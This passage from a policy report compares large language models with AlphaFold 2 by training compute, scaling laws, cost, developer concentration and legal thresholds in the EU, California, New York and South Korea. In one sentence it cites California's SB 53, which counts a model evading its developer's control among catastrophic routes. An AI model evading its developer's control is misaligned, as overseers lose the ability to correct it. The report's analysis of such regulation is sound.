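| GLM-5 (2026), open-weight | 744 billion total, 40 billion active, disclosed | 8.0 × 10³ total, 4.3 × 10² active | 28.5 trillion tokens, disclosed | 6.8 × 10²⁴, calculated | 2.3 × 10³ |
| GPT-4.5 (2025), closed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 6.4 × 10²⁵, estimated | 2.1 × 10⁴ |
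| Claude Opus 4 (2025), closed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1.5 × 10²⁶, estimated | 5.0 × 10⁴ |
| Grok-3 (2025), closed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4.6 × 10²⁶, estimated | 1.5 × 10⁵ |

The training data has no ratio because a protein sample and a token are different units.

The gap in compute ranges from two orders of magnitude for GPT-3 (2020) to five for xAI's Grok-3. The estimates for closed models date from mid-2025, so the gap may well be larger for the largest models of late 2026.

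These estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI bases its figure for Grok-3 on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. For some other closed models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is even less certain because it depends on a guess about how far Anthropic had scaled up from an earlier model.

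These errors are small compared with the gap. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of about 31 times in either direction for estimates it labels speculative. If the figure for Claude Opus 4 were 31 times too high, the model would still have used about 1,600 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2. The same error would matter a lot in a comparison between two large language models.

### Why language models grew

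Language models grew so much because researchers found that they could predict the benefit of size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured their loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) ≈ (*N*꜀ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

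*N*꜀ is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplied the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Loss fell in a similar way with more data (an exponent of 0.095) and more compute (0.050). These are modest gains for a tenfold increase, but they were regular enough that a company could estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters and much less on more data. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

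Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that this balance was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) ≈ 1.69 + 406 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 / *D*⁰·²⁸

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the formula, its limited size adds only 0.05 to the loss, but its limited data adds 0.25. DeepMind then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.08 and its limited data adds 0.16, so the total is lower, and it did better than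 Gopher on most of the tests DeepMind ran.

The rule of thumb from this work is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger, because 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10. Many developers have since used more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

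Protein models also improve with scale. *SimpleFold* presents six versions of a model, with between 94 million and 2.86 billion parameters, and the larger ones predicted structures better when they had enough training. Accuracy also tended to rise as the training set grew from 160,000 structures to 8.6 million, most of which were predictions by other programs. Future protein models could therefore be much larger than AlphaFold 2.

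Biology models, however, have grown more slowly in recent years. Epoch AI compares protein language models, which learn from sequences and can generate new ones, with specialised models like AlphaFold, which predict particular properties. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised ones. Since 2022, compute for the leading specialised models has grown about 2.2 times a year, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.4. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) used a growth rate of 4 times a year for the largest AI models. If both rates held, the gap between the largest AI models and the specialised biology models would widen, but the range for biology is too broad to be sure.

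### What has changed since the scaling laws

The scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers now add more training afterwards, much of it by reinforcement learning. For example, the model might attempt mathematics problems while a program scores its answers, and training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing out many long attempts takes a lot of computation, and 6*ND* excludes all of it if *D* covers only the pretraining text.

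This makes training compute harder to estimate from outside. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because their benchmark scores depend partly on extra computation when they run. It concludes only that each probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, based on OpenAI's resources and the models that o1 and o3 were likely built on.

GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this trend with GPT-5 would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

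One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, and OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and to serve its users. The other was that training models to reason had become a cheaper way to improve them.

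The article treats this as a pause, because post-training was becoming expensive too and large pretraining runs might soon look attractive again, though You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. A definition that required each new model to be larger than the last would have excluded GPT-5, even though OpenAI released it as its best model.

Inference compute has grown as well, partly because reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer. A dense model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* FLOP per token in a forward pass, compared with 6*N* in training. Its inference compute therefore matches its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 47 trillion tokens. Whether a model reaches or passes that point depends on how heavily it is used.

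The gap between the two kinds of system is much smaller for a single use than for training. Llama 3.1 405B does about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, not counting the user's question. On *SimpleFold*'s figures, this is about 26 times what AlphaFold 2 needs for one pass over a 256-amino-acid protein, or 7 times what it needs with three rounds of recycling. Longer proteins would narrow the gap further, so most of the difference in total inference computation must come from how often people use each system.

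### Which measure works best as a test

Parameter counts are easy to understand, and easy to check when a developer publishes the model, but they are mostly secret for closed models. A second problem is that mixture-of-experts models have two counts, total parameters and the parameters active for each token, which can differ by a factor of 30. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but less than a tenth as many active ones, and its training took about one-thirteenth of the computation. The South Korean definition would include both models without distinguishing between them.

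Counting training data works well only for comparing models within one field. Even for AlphaFold 2 alone, the total depends on what is counted. The 3.1 billion amino acids mentioned above cover only the proteins whose structures it was trained to predict. Each of these came with an alignment of 128 sequences in the first stage of training and 512 in the second. Counting every position in those alignments gives about 620 billion, roughly 200 times as many. Both counts are valid, so AlphaFold 2's training data can look either about a hundredth the size of GPT-3's 300 billion tokens or twice as large.

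Compute is the best of the three measures for comparing systems from different fields. A multiplication in a protein program is the same operation as one in a chatbot, and outsiders can often estimate the total from hardware, data or performance. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally, although 16-bit operations need fewer hardware resources. Training compute also omits inference, so the computation consumed by a model's users has to be measured separately.

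High training compute does not show that a model is general. The first two models that Rahman and colleagues found above 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. Both played the board game Go, so they were at least as narrow as AlphaFold 2, yet on these estimates they used over 30 times as much training compute. The next model of similar scale, a Google chatbot called Meena, appeared in 2020. If compute were the only test, two Go programs would have been the leading examples of hyperscaled AI for about three years, so the definition also needs its tests of output and breadth.

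Narrow systems become rare at higher levels of compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It also searched for models in biology, audio generation and game-playing, and found none at that scale. Nearly all of the 33 were language models or multimodal models that also handle language, and the others were video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. The largest models have therefore tended to be broad, although AlphaGo shows that a large system can be narrow.

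Any fixed threshold will go out of date, including the compute thresholds that lawmakers use. GPT-3 was exceptionally large in 2020, but Kimi K2 used about ten times as much training compute and was still far behind the largest closed models of its year. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A test for "very large" should therefore compare a model's training compute with that of the largest models of the same period. A model within a factor of ten of the largest could reasonably count as very large, though the factor is arbitrary and estimates for closed models are often too rough to settle borderline cases.

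## Why so few organisations build these models

The number of developers that have built very large models depends on the cut-off and the year. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP in April 2024, when reaching that level cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The models came from 18 countries. Companies built 71 of them, and universities and government institutions built a few.

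The list is much shorter at 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at this scale, from 12 developers. Seven of the developers were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai). The others were Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together built 19 of the 33 models. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

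| Cut-off (FLOP) | Date | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | April 2024 | 81 | Not counted, from 18 countries |
| 10²³ | May 2025 | At least 324 | Not counted |
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 |
| 10²⁶ | Mid-2025 | 2 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 2030, projected | 235 (61 to 528) | Not projected |

The projection comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it was in the past. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much companies will invest or how many models they will release. A company that trains three models counts three times, so 235 models would mean far fewer than 235 developers.

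Far fewer models count as very large if the cut-off is set relative to the largest model of the year. In the same median scenario, there could be hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 of the notable models released that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest.

Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models after early 2025, so computing capacity is a better guide to which organisations lead in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more capacity than OpenAI.

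All five belong to American companies, though Epoch AI has not yet produced estimates for Chinese developers. Even SpaceXAI's chips, running together at 40% of peak speed, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. All five companies can therefore train a model above that cut-off, whether or not they have done so.

### What a developer has to pay for

Training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a statement in a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, a bill on frontier AI. A rough calculation for Grok 4 gives a similar figure. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run would take about 350 million chip-hours, or about $700 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Smaller models from the same companies can cost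 much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train.

Buying the chips costs far more than renting them for one run. Epoch AI assumes a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100, including servers and networking. At that price, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $390–790 million, while renting them for 67 days at $2 an hour would cost about $53 million. Estimates of a model's cost can therefore differ widely depending on whether they count buying or renting the chips. Both figures leave out the research that comes before the final training run. Developers spend a minority of their research and development computing budget on final training runs, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

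Money doesn't guarantee access to chips. Nvidia has a near-monopoly on the processors used for AI, and US export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Supply was so tight in the first months of 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. Amazon built one of the largest known sites for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and at a cost of about $35 billion. Epoch AI expects power to be the tightest limit on growth up to 2030.

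Developers have to raise this money before they make a profit. In late 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. It then spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. But Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast, so investors' willingness to fund it doesn't show that they would fund a newcomer on the same scale.

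Data is probably a smaller barrier. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, the economist Martens (2025) argues that developers had nearly run out of new human-written text by mid-2024. Epoch AI thinks limited text is unlikely to stop developers from scaling up their models before 2030, partly because they are getting better at training on text that models generate. Either way, a shortage of public text affects established companies as well as new ones.

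Skilled staff are scarce too. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages. But a well-funded newcomer can hire researchers from other companies faster than it can build a gigawatt data centre.

In 2023, the AI Now Institute predicted that start-ups would struggle to enter this market because the big technology firms already had more money and expertise. xAI, founded that year, trained the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years later. This shows that a new company can reach the frontier quickly, but xAI had billions of dollars and the backing of one of the world's richest people.

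### How the companies depend on each other

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta together hold about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some of these companies supply their own competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its DeepMind lab builds competing models. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most cloud companies need Nvidia's chips, although Google and Amazon also have their own.

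The suppliers also depend on the model developers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, some of it for leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new chips. Epoch AI expects spending across the industry to approach $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world economic output. The cloud companies' spending uses up most of their operating profits. If demand for large models fell, they would have data centres they could not fill, and Nvidia would lose orders.

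The five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller language-model companies, recommendation systems and other uses. There are therefore enough chips for more developers to train very large models, but those developers would have to outbid the current users.

### Evidence that the barrier is falling

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual example of building these models more cheaply. In December 2024, it reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In 2025, it said the further training that turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, cost about $294,000.

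The $5.6 million figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and experiments. The $294,000 figure excludes the cost of V3, which R1 depends on. Martens likewise objects that the low-cost claim for R1 covers only the last stage of training.

DeepSeek also needed access to chips. It claimed to have only 2,500 high-end Nvidia processors, according to Martens, whereas Amodei estimated it had about 50,000 chips of varying quality. At Epoch AI's prices for an H100, 50,000 chips would cost $1.2–2.4 billion, though the weaker ones would be cheaper. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls on chips to China, so he has reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

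Amodei argued that DeepSeek had cut training costs by a factor of eight but that its model was only half as good as the best, for a net gain of about fourfold, which would be in line with the existing trend. This calculation is rough, because a model that is half as good doesn't necessarily cost half as much to train. Even a fourfold saving would let many more companies build a model of that quality.

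Distillation can lower costs further. A developer has a strong "teacher" model generate worked answers, then trains a smaller "student" model on them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of written-out reasoning in its work on R1. In February 2025, another team fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples, using about seven chip-hours. But someone has to build the teacher first, and Martens cites research showing that students can do worse when the gap in capability is too large.

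Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have stayed close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. A later comparison of cyber capabilities found a gap of 6–7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. These lags measure how long a given level of performance took to become freely available, not how much it cost to reach. Open-weight developers might fall further behind if they rely partly on distillation and closed developers find a way to prevent it.

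Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of this improvement range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. If chip prices stayed the same, matching the performance of a $700 million training run three years later would cost about $120 million at the slower rate and about $5 million at the faster one.

### Why it stays high at the frontier

Improved methods make it cheaper to match an existing model, but the leading developers use the savings to build a better one. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is near the top of the range for yearly efficiency gains from improved methods. A company that waits three years to copy today's best model will pay much less, but by then the best model will be much larger.

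OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less income to spend on training.

OpenAI and Anthropic might also pull further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15–20% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would pass 80% within five years (0.2 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 0.84). Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, and the two companies could not keep growing faster than their suppliers forever.

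### What a small number means for harm

When many organisations build on the same model, they share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals use language models to summarise patients' notes, and each model has a 1% chance of an undetected fault that makes it omit allergies. If every hospital uses a different model, on average one hospital will have the fault. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none will have the fault and a 1% chance that all 100 will. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, so a serious fault in one of its models could affect people in many countries at once.

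A shared model is also easier to repair, since the developer can correct it once for everybody. This works well for a closed model on the developer's own servers, but people may keep running old copies of an open-weight model for years.

Concentration also lets a few companies decide what the models refuse to do, how much they cost and when they are ready for release. A hospital or small software company that disagrees can switch suppliers, but it can't realistically train an equally capable model itself. Open-weight models weaken this control because users can modify them and don't need the developer's permission to keep using them.

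A government can supervise five companies more closely than 50. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 23% with five developers and about 92% with 50. Epoch AI makes the related point that as hundreds of models pass fixed compute thresholds, regulators will need either more staff or higher thresholds.

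Even a small number of companies can be hard to supervise. They may know far more about their models than the regulator does, and a government that depends on them for its own services may hesitate to punish them. Close supervision is probably more practical when there are fewer developers, but a failure of supervision also does more harm.

### Whether "few developers" belongs in the definition

The number of developers is better treated as a consequence of the definition than as part of it. Suppose someone discovered a way to train an exact copy of today's largest model for $1 million. Within a year, hundreds of organisations might have one. If the definition required that few organisations build such models, the original would no longer count as hyperscaled generative AI, even though its parameters, answers and electricity use per answer had not changed.

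The test is also barely needed to distinguish these models from AlphaFold 2, which already fails the tests of output, breadth and size. Models that pass those three tests currently nearly always come from a few developers, because training them is so expensive.

Concentration can only be a finding about these models if their definition leaves it out. A critic of the large technology companies could reply that concentration is the main reason to have a special term for them, but that is a reason to study who builds them, not to make concentration part of the definition. A claim that "few" organisations build them also needs a cut-off and a date. In mid-2025, the count was 12 organisations at 10²⁵ FLOP and at most two or so at 10²⁶.

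## How laws draw the line, and the models that test it

Lawmakers who want special rules for the largest AI models also have to choose a cut-off. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute, with thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. None uses the term "hyperscaled generative AI", but their definitions combine several of the same tests, so they can help show how well those tests work.

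### The European Union: 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. This definition, in Article 3(63), sets no numerical threshold and lists no tasks, so a developer can't easily tell whether a model qualifies. As a rough guide, Recital 98 states that a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if it was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself rather than from human labels.

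The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned this into a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. It singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

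The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. It had based that figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits trained only for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

The new line is roughly the compute that developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data, but a model with more parameters doesn't always take more compute to train. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is below the line, even though the model has more than enough parameters for Recital 98. Another example has 600 million parameters, too few for Recital 98, but it is above the line because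 its 36 trillion training tokens bring its compute to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission decides disputed cases by how general the model is. It would not count a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose, even though the model generates text, because it performs only one task. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still count if it is unusually general. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

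The duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the documentation, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

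A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over four times what Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2 from scratch. Almost nobody who adapts a model of that size will use that much compute.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this category if its cumulative training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users among the criteria. Providers must test their models, including by trying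 to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. By April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models looked likely to pass it within months.

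The lower line applies to many more companies than the higher one, which is meant for the handful that build the largest models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. On 29 August, its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

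These rules exclude narrow systems of any size, but other parts of the AI Act cover some of them based on their use. For instance, a small program that sorts job applications can count as "high-risk" because recruitment is on the act's list of sensitive areas. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

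### AlphaFold 2 and Grok 4.3 under the European test

AlphaFold 2 fails the EU's test at every step.

1. **Compute.** The higher estimate for its training is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thirtieth of 10²³. Six full training runs would come to about a fifth.
2. **Output.** It returns the positions of atoms. It can't generate language, or make images or video from text.
3. **Generality.** It predicts protein structures and does nothing else, so it can't qualify as an unusually general small model.

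AlphaFold is therefore not a general-purpose AI model, so it can't be classed as a model with systemic risk. A much larger AlphaFold would be classified the same way. In one of the Commission's examples, a model of weather or other physical systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the definition because of its output and its narrow range of tasks.

The procedure has more steps for a frontier model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, including xAI's Grok 4.3.

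1. **Compute.** Outsiders don't know the exact figure, but Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier Grok 4 is 5,000 times the 10²³ line, so Grok 4.3 is almost certainly above it.
2. **Output.** It generates text.
3. **Generality.** It takes requests from almost any field, so the exception for narrow models doesn't apply. Grok 4.3 is a general-purpose AI model.
4. **Systemic risk.** To stay under 10²⁵ FLOP, xAI would have had to train Grok 4.3 with less than a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. The law therefore very probably presumes that it has systemic risk.
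5. **Notification.** The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the line, which can be before training ends. It gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, and the guidelines tolerate an error of 30%.
6. **Objection.** The provider can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, and has to supply the evidence. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than a reason to reclassify the model. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

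If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 can also have the 2027 deadline if it shares a pretraining run with one from early 2025.

### California, New York and South Korea: 10²⁶ FLOP

California's SB 53 covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes it as the first US state law to regulate such developers directly. The compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a Go program trained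 with 10²⁷ operations would not qualify.

The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenues over $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law also requires transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The revenue test exempts small companies from publishing a framework, but it also exempts a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue, even if it trains one of the largest models in the world.

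The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) uses "catastrophic" narrowly, for a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through particular routes such as help with weapons, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet this definition. In the law's findings, lawmakers also accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

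New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes similar duties to report incidents and publish safety information. Sexton points out that neither state has an explicit power, as the European Commission does, to add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. Sexton favours a federal definition based on capabilities, which officials could revise as models improve. This would follow the frontier better than a fixed number, but developers would find it harder to predict, before training a model, whether the law would cover it.

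South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its enforcement decree also sets the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. The duties apply only if the system meets further criteria for how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Its operator must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the fine itself would hardly matter to a company that can afford that much compute.

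The decree sets a far higher bar for size than the science ministry's 2021 description of hyperscale AI, which HyperCLOVA met. GPT-3, which was nearly as large as HyperCLOVA, was trained with about 1/320 of the decree's compute threshold. South Korea's act also has rules that cover smaller systems. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using AI and label what it produces, and "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending have additional duties, whatever their size.

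### The American order of 2023

In October 2023, U.S. President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because officials worried that even much smaller models of this kind could help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

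AlphaFold 2's training compute was about one-thirtieth of even the order's threshold for biological models. The order was still unusual in treating narrowness as a reason to lower the threshold, whereas the EU and California treat it as a reason to exclude a model.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Main duties | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10²³, as a guide | Generates language, or images or video from text; wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Narrow systems of any size |
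| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵, as a presumption | General-purpose; as capable as the most advanced models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Less capable general models |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Broad data, general output, many tasks; revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Smaller models; harms that are not catastrophic |
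| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Smaller models |
| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10²⁶ | Advanced technology, serious effects on people | Risk reduction, accident monitoring | Smaller models, which other parts of the act may cover |
| US order of 2023, revoked | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Biological line applied to models trained primarily on sequences | Reports to the government | Nearly all models of its time |

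### Six difficult cases

The laws agree on how to classify AlphaFold 2 and the largest chatbots. Systems that pass only some of the four tests are harder to classify. In the table below, "very large" means within a factor of ten of the largest models of the same period.

| System | Generative? | General? | Very large? | Built by few? | Hyperscaled generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No, it chooses moves | No, Go only | Yes, for 2017 | Yes, at the time | No |
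| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | By method, but not by output | No, molecular structures only | No | No, several groups have built similar programs | No |
| ESM3 (2024) | Yes, proteins | No, proteins only | No, though large for biology | Arguable | No |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Yes, DNA | No, though it has many uses in biology | No, though large for biology | Arguable | No |
| Small language model distilled from a large one | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
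| Language-model agent that calls AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its language model is | Yes, if its language model is | Yes, if its language model is |

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on games the program played against itself, 29 million of them for the strongest version. It took in the positions of the stones and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Rahman and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, used over ten times as much compute as any model before them. The European Commission's guidelines directly address large but narrow systems like these, using the example of a chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Commission excludes.

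AlphaFold 3 makes the word "generative" harder to apply. Published in May 2024 by DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Unlike AlphaFold 2, which calculates one structure, it uses diffusion, which starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the randomness, so two runs can end in different structures. Like chatbots, it can hallucinate, for example by predicting a neat shape for a disordered part of a protein.

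But AlphaFold 3 is still meant to predict a structure that a laboratory can check. It is generative if the term is defined by how a program works, but not if it is defined by whether the program produces text, images, sound or code. Its classification is the same under either definition because it fails the test of breadth.

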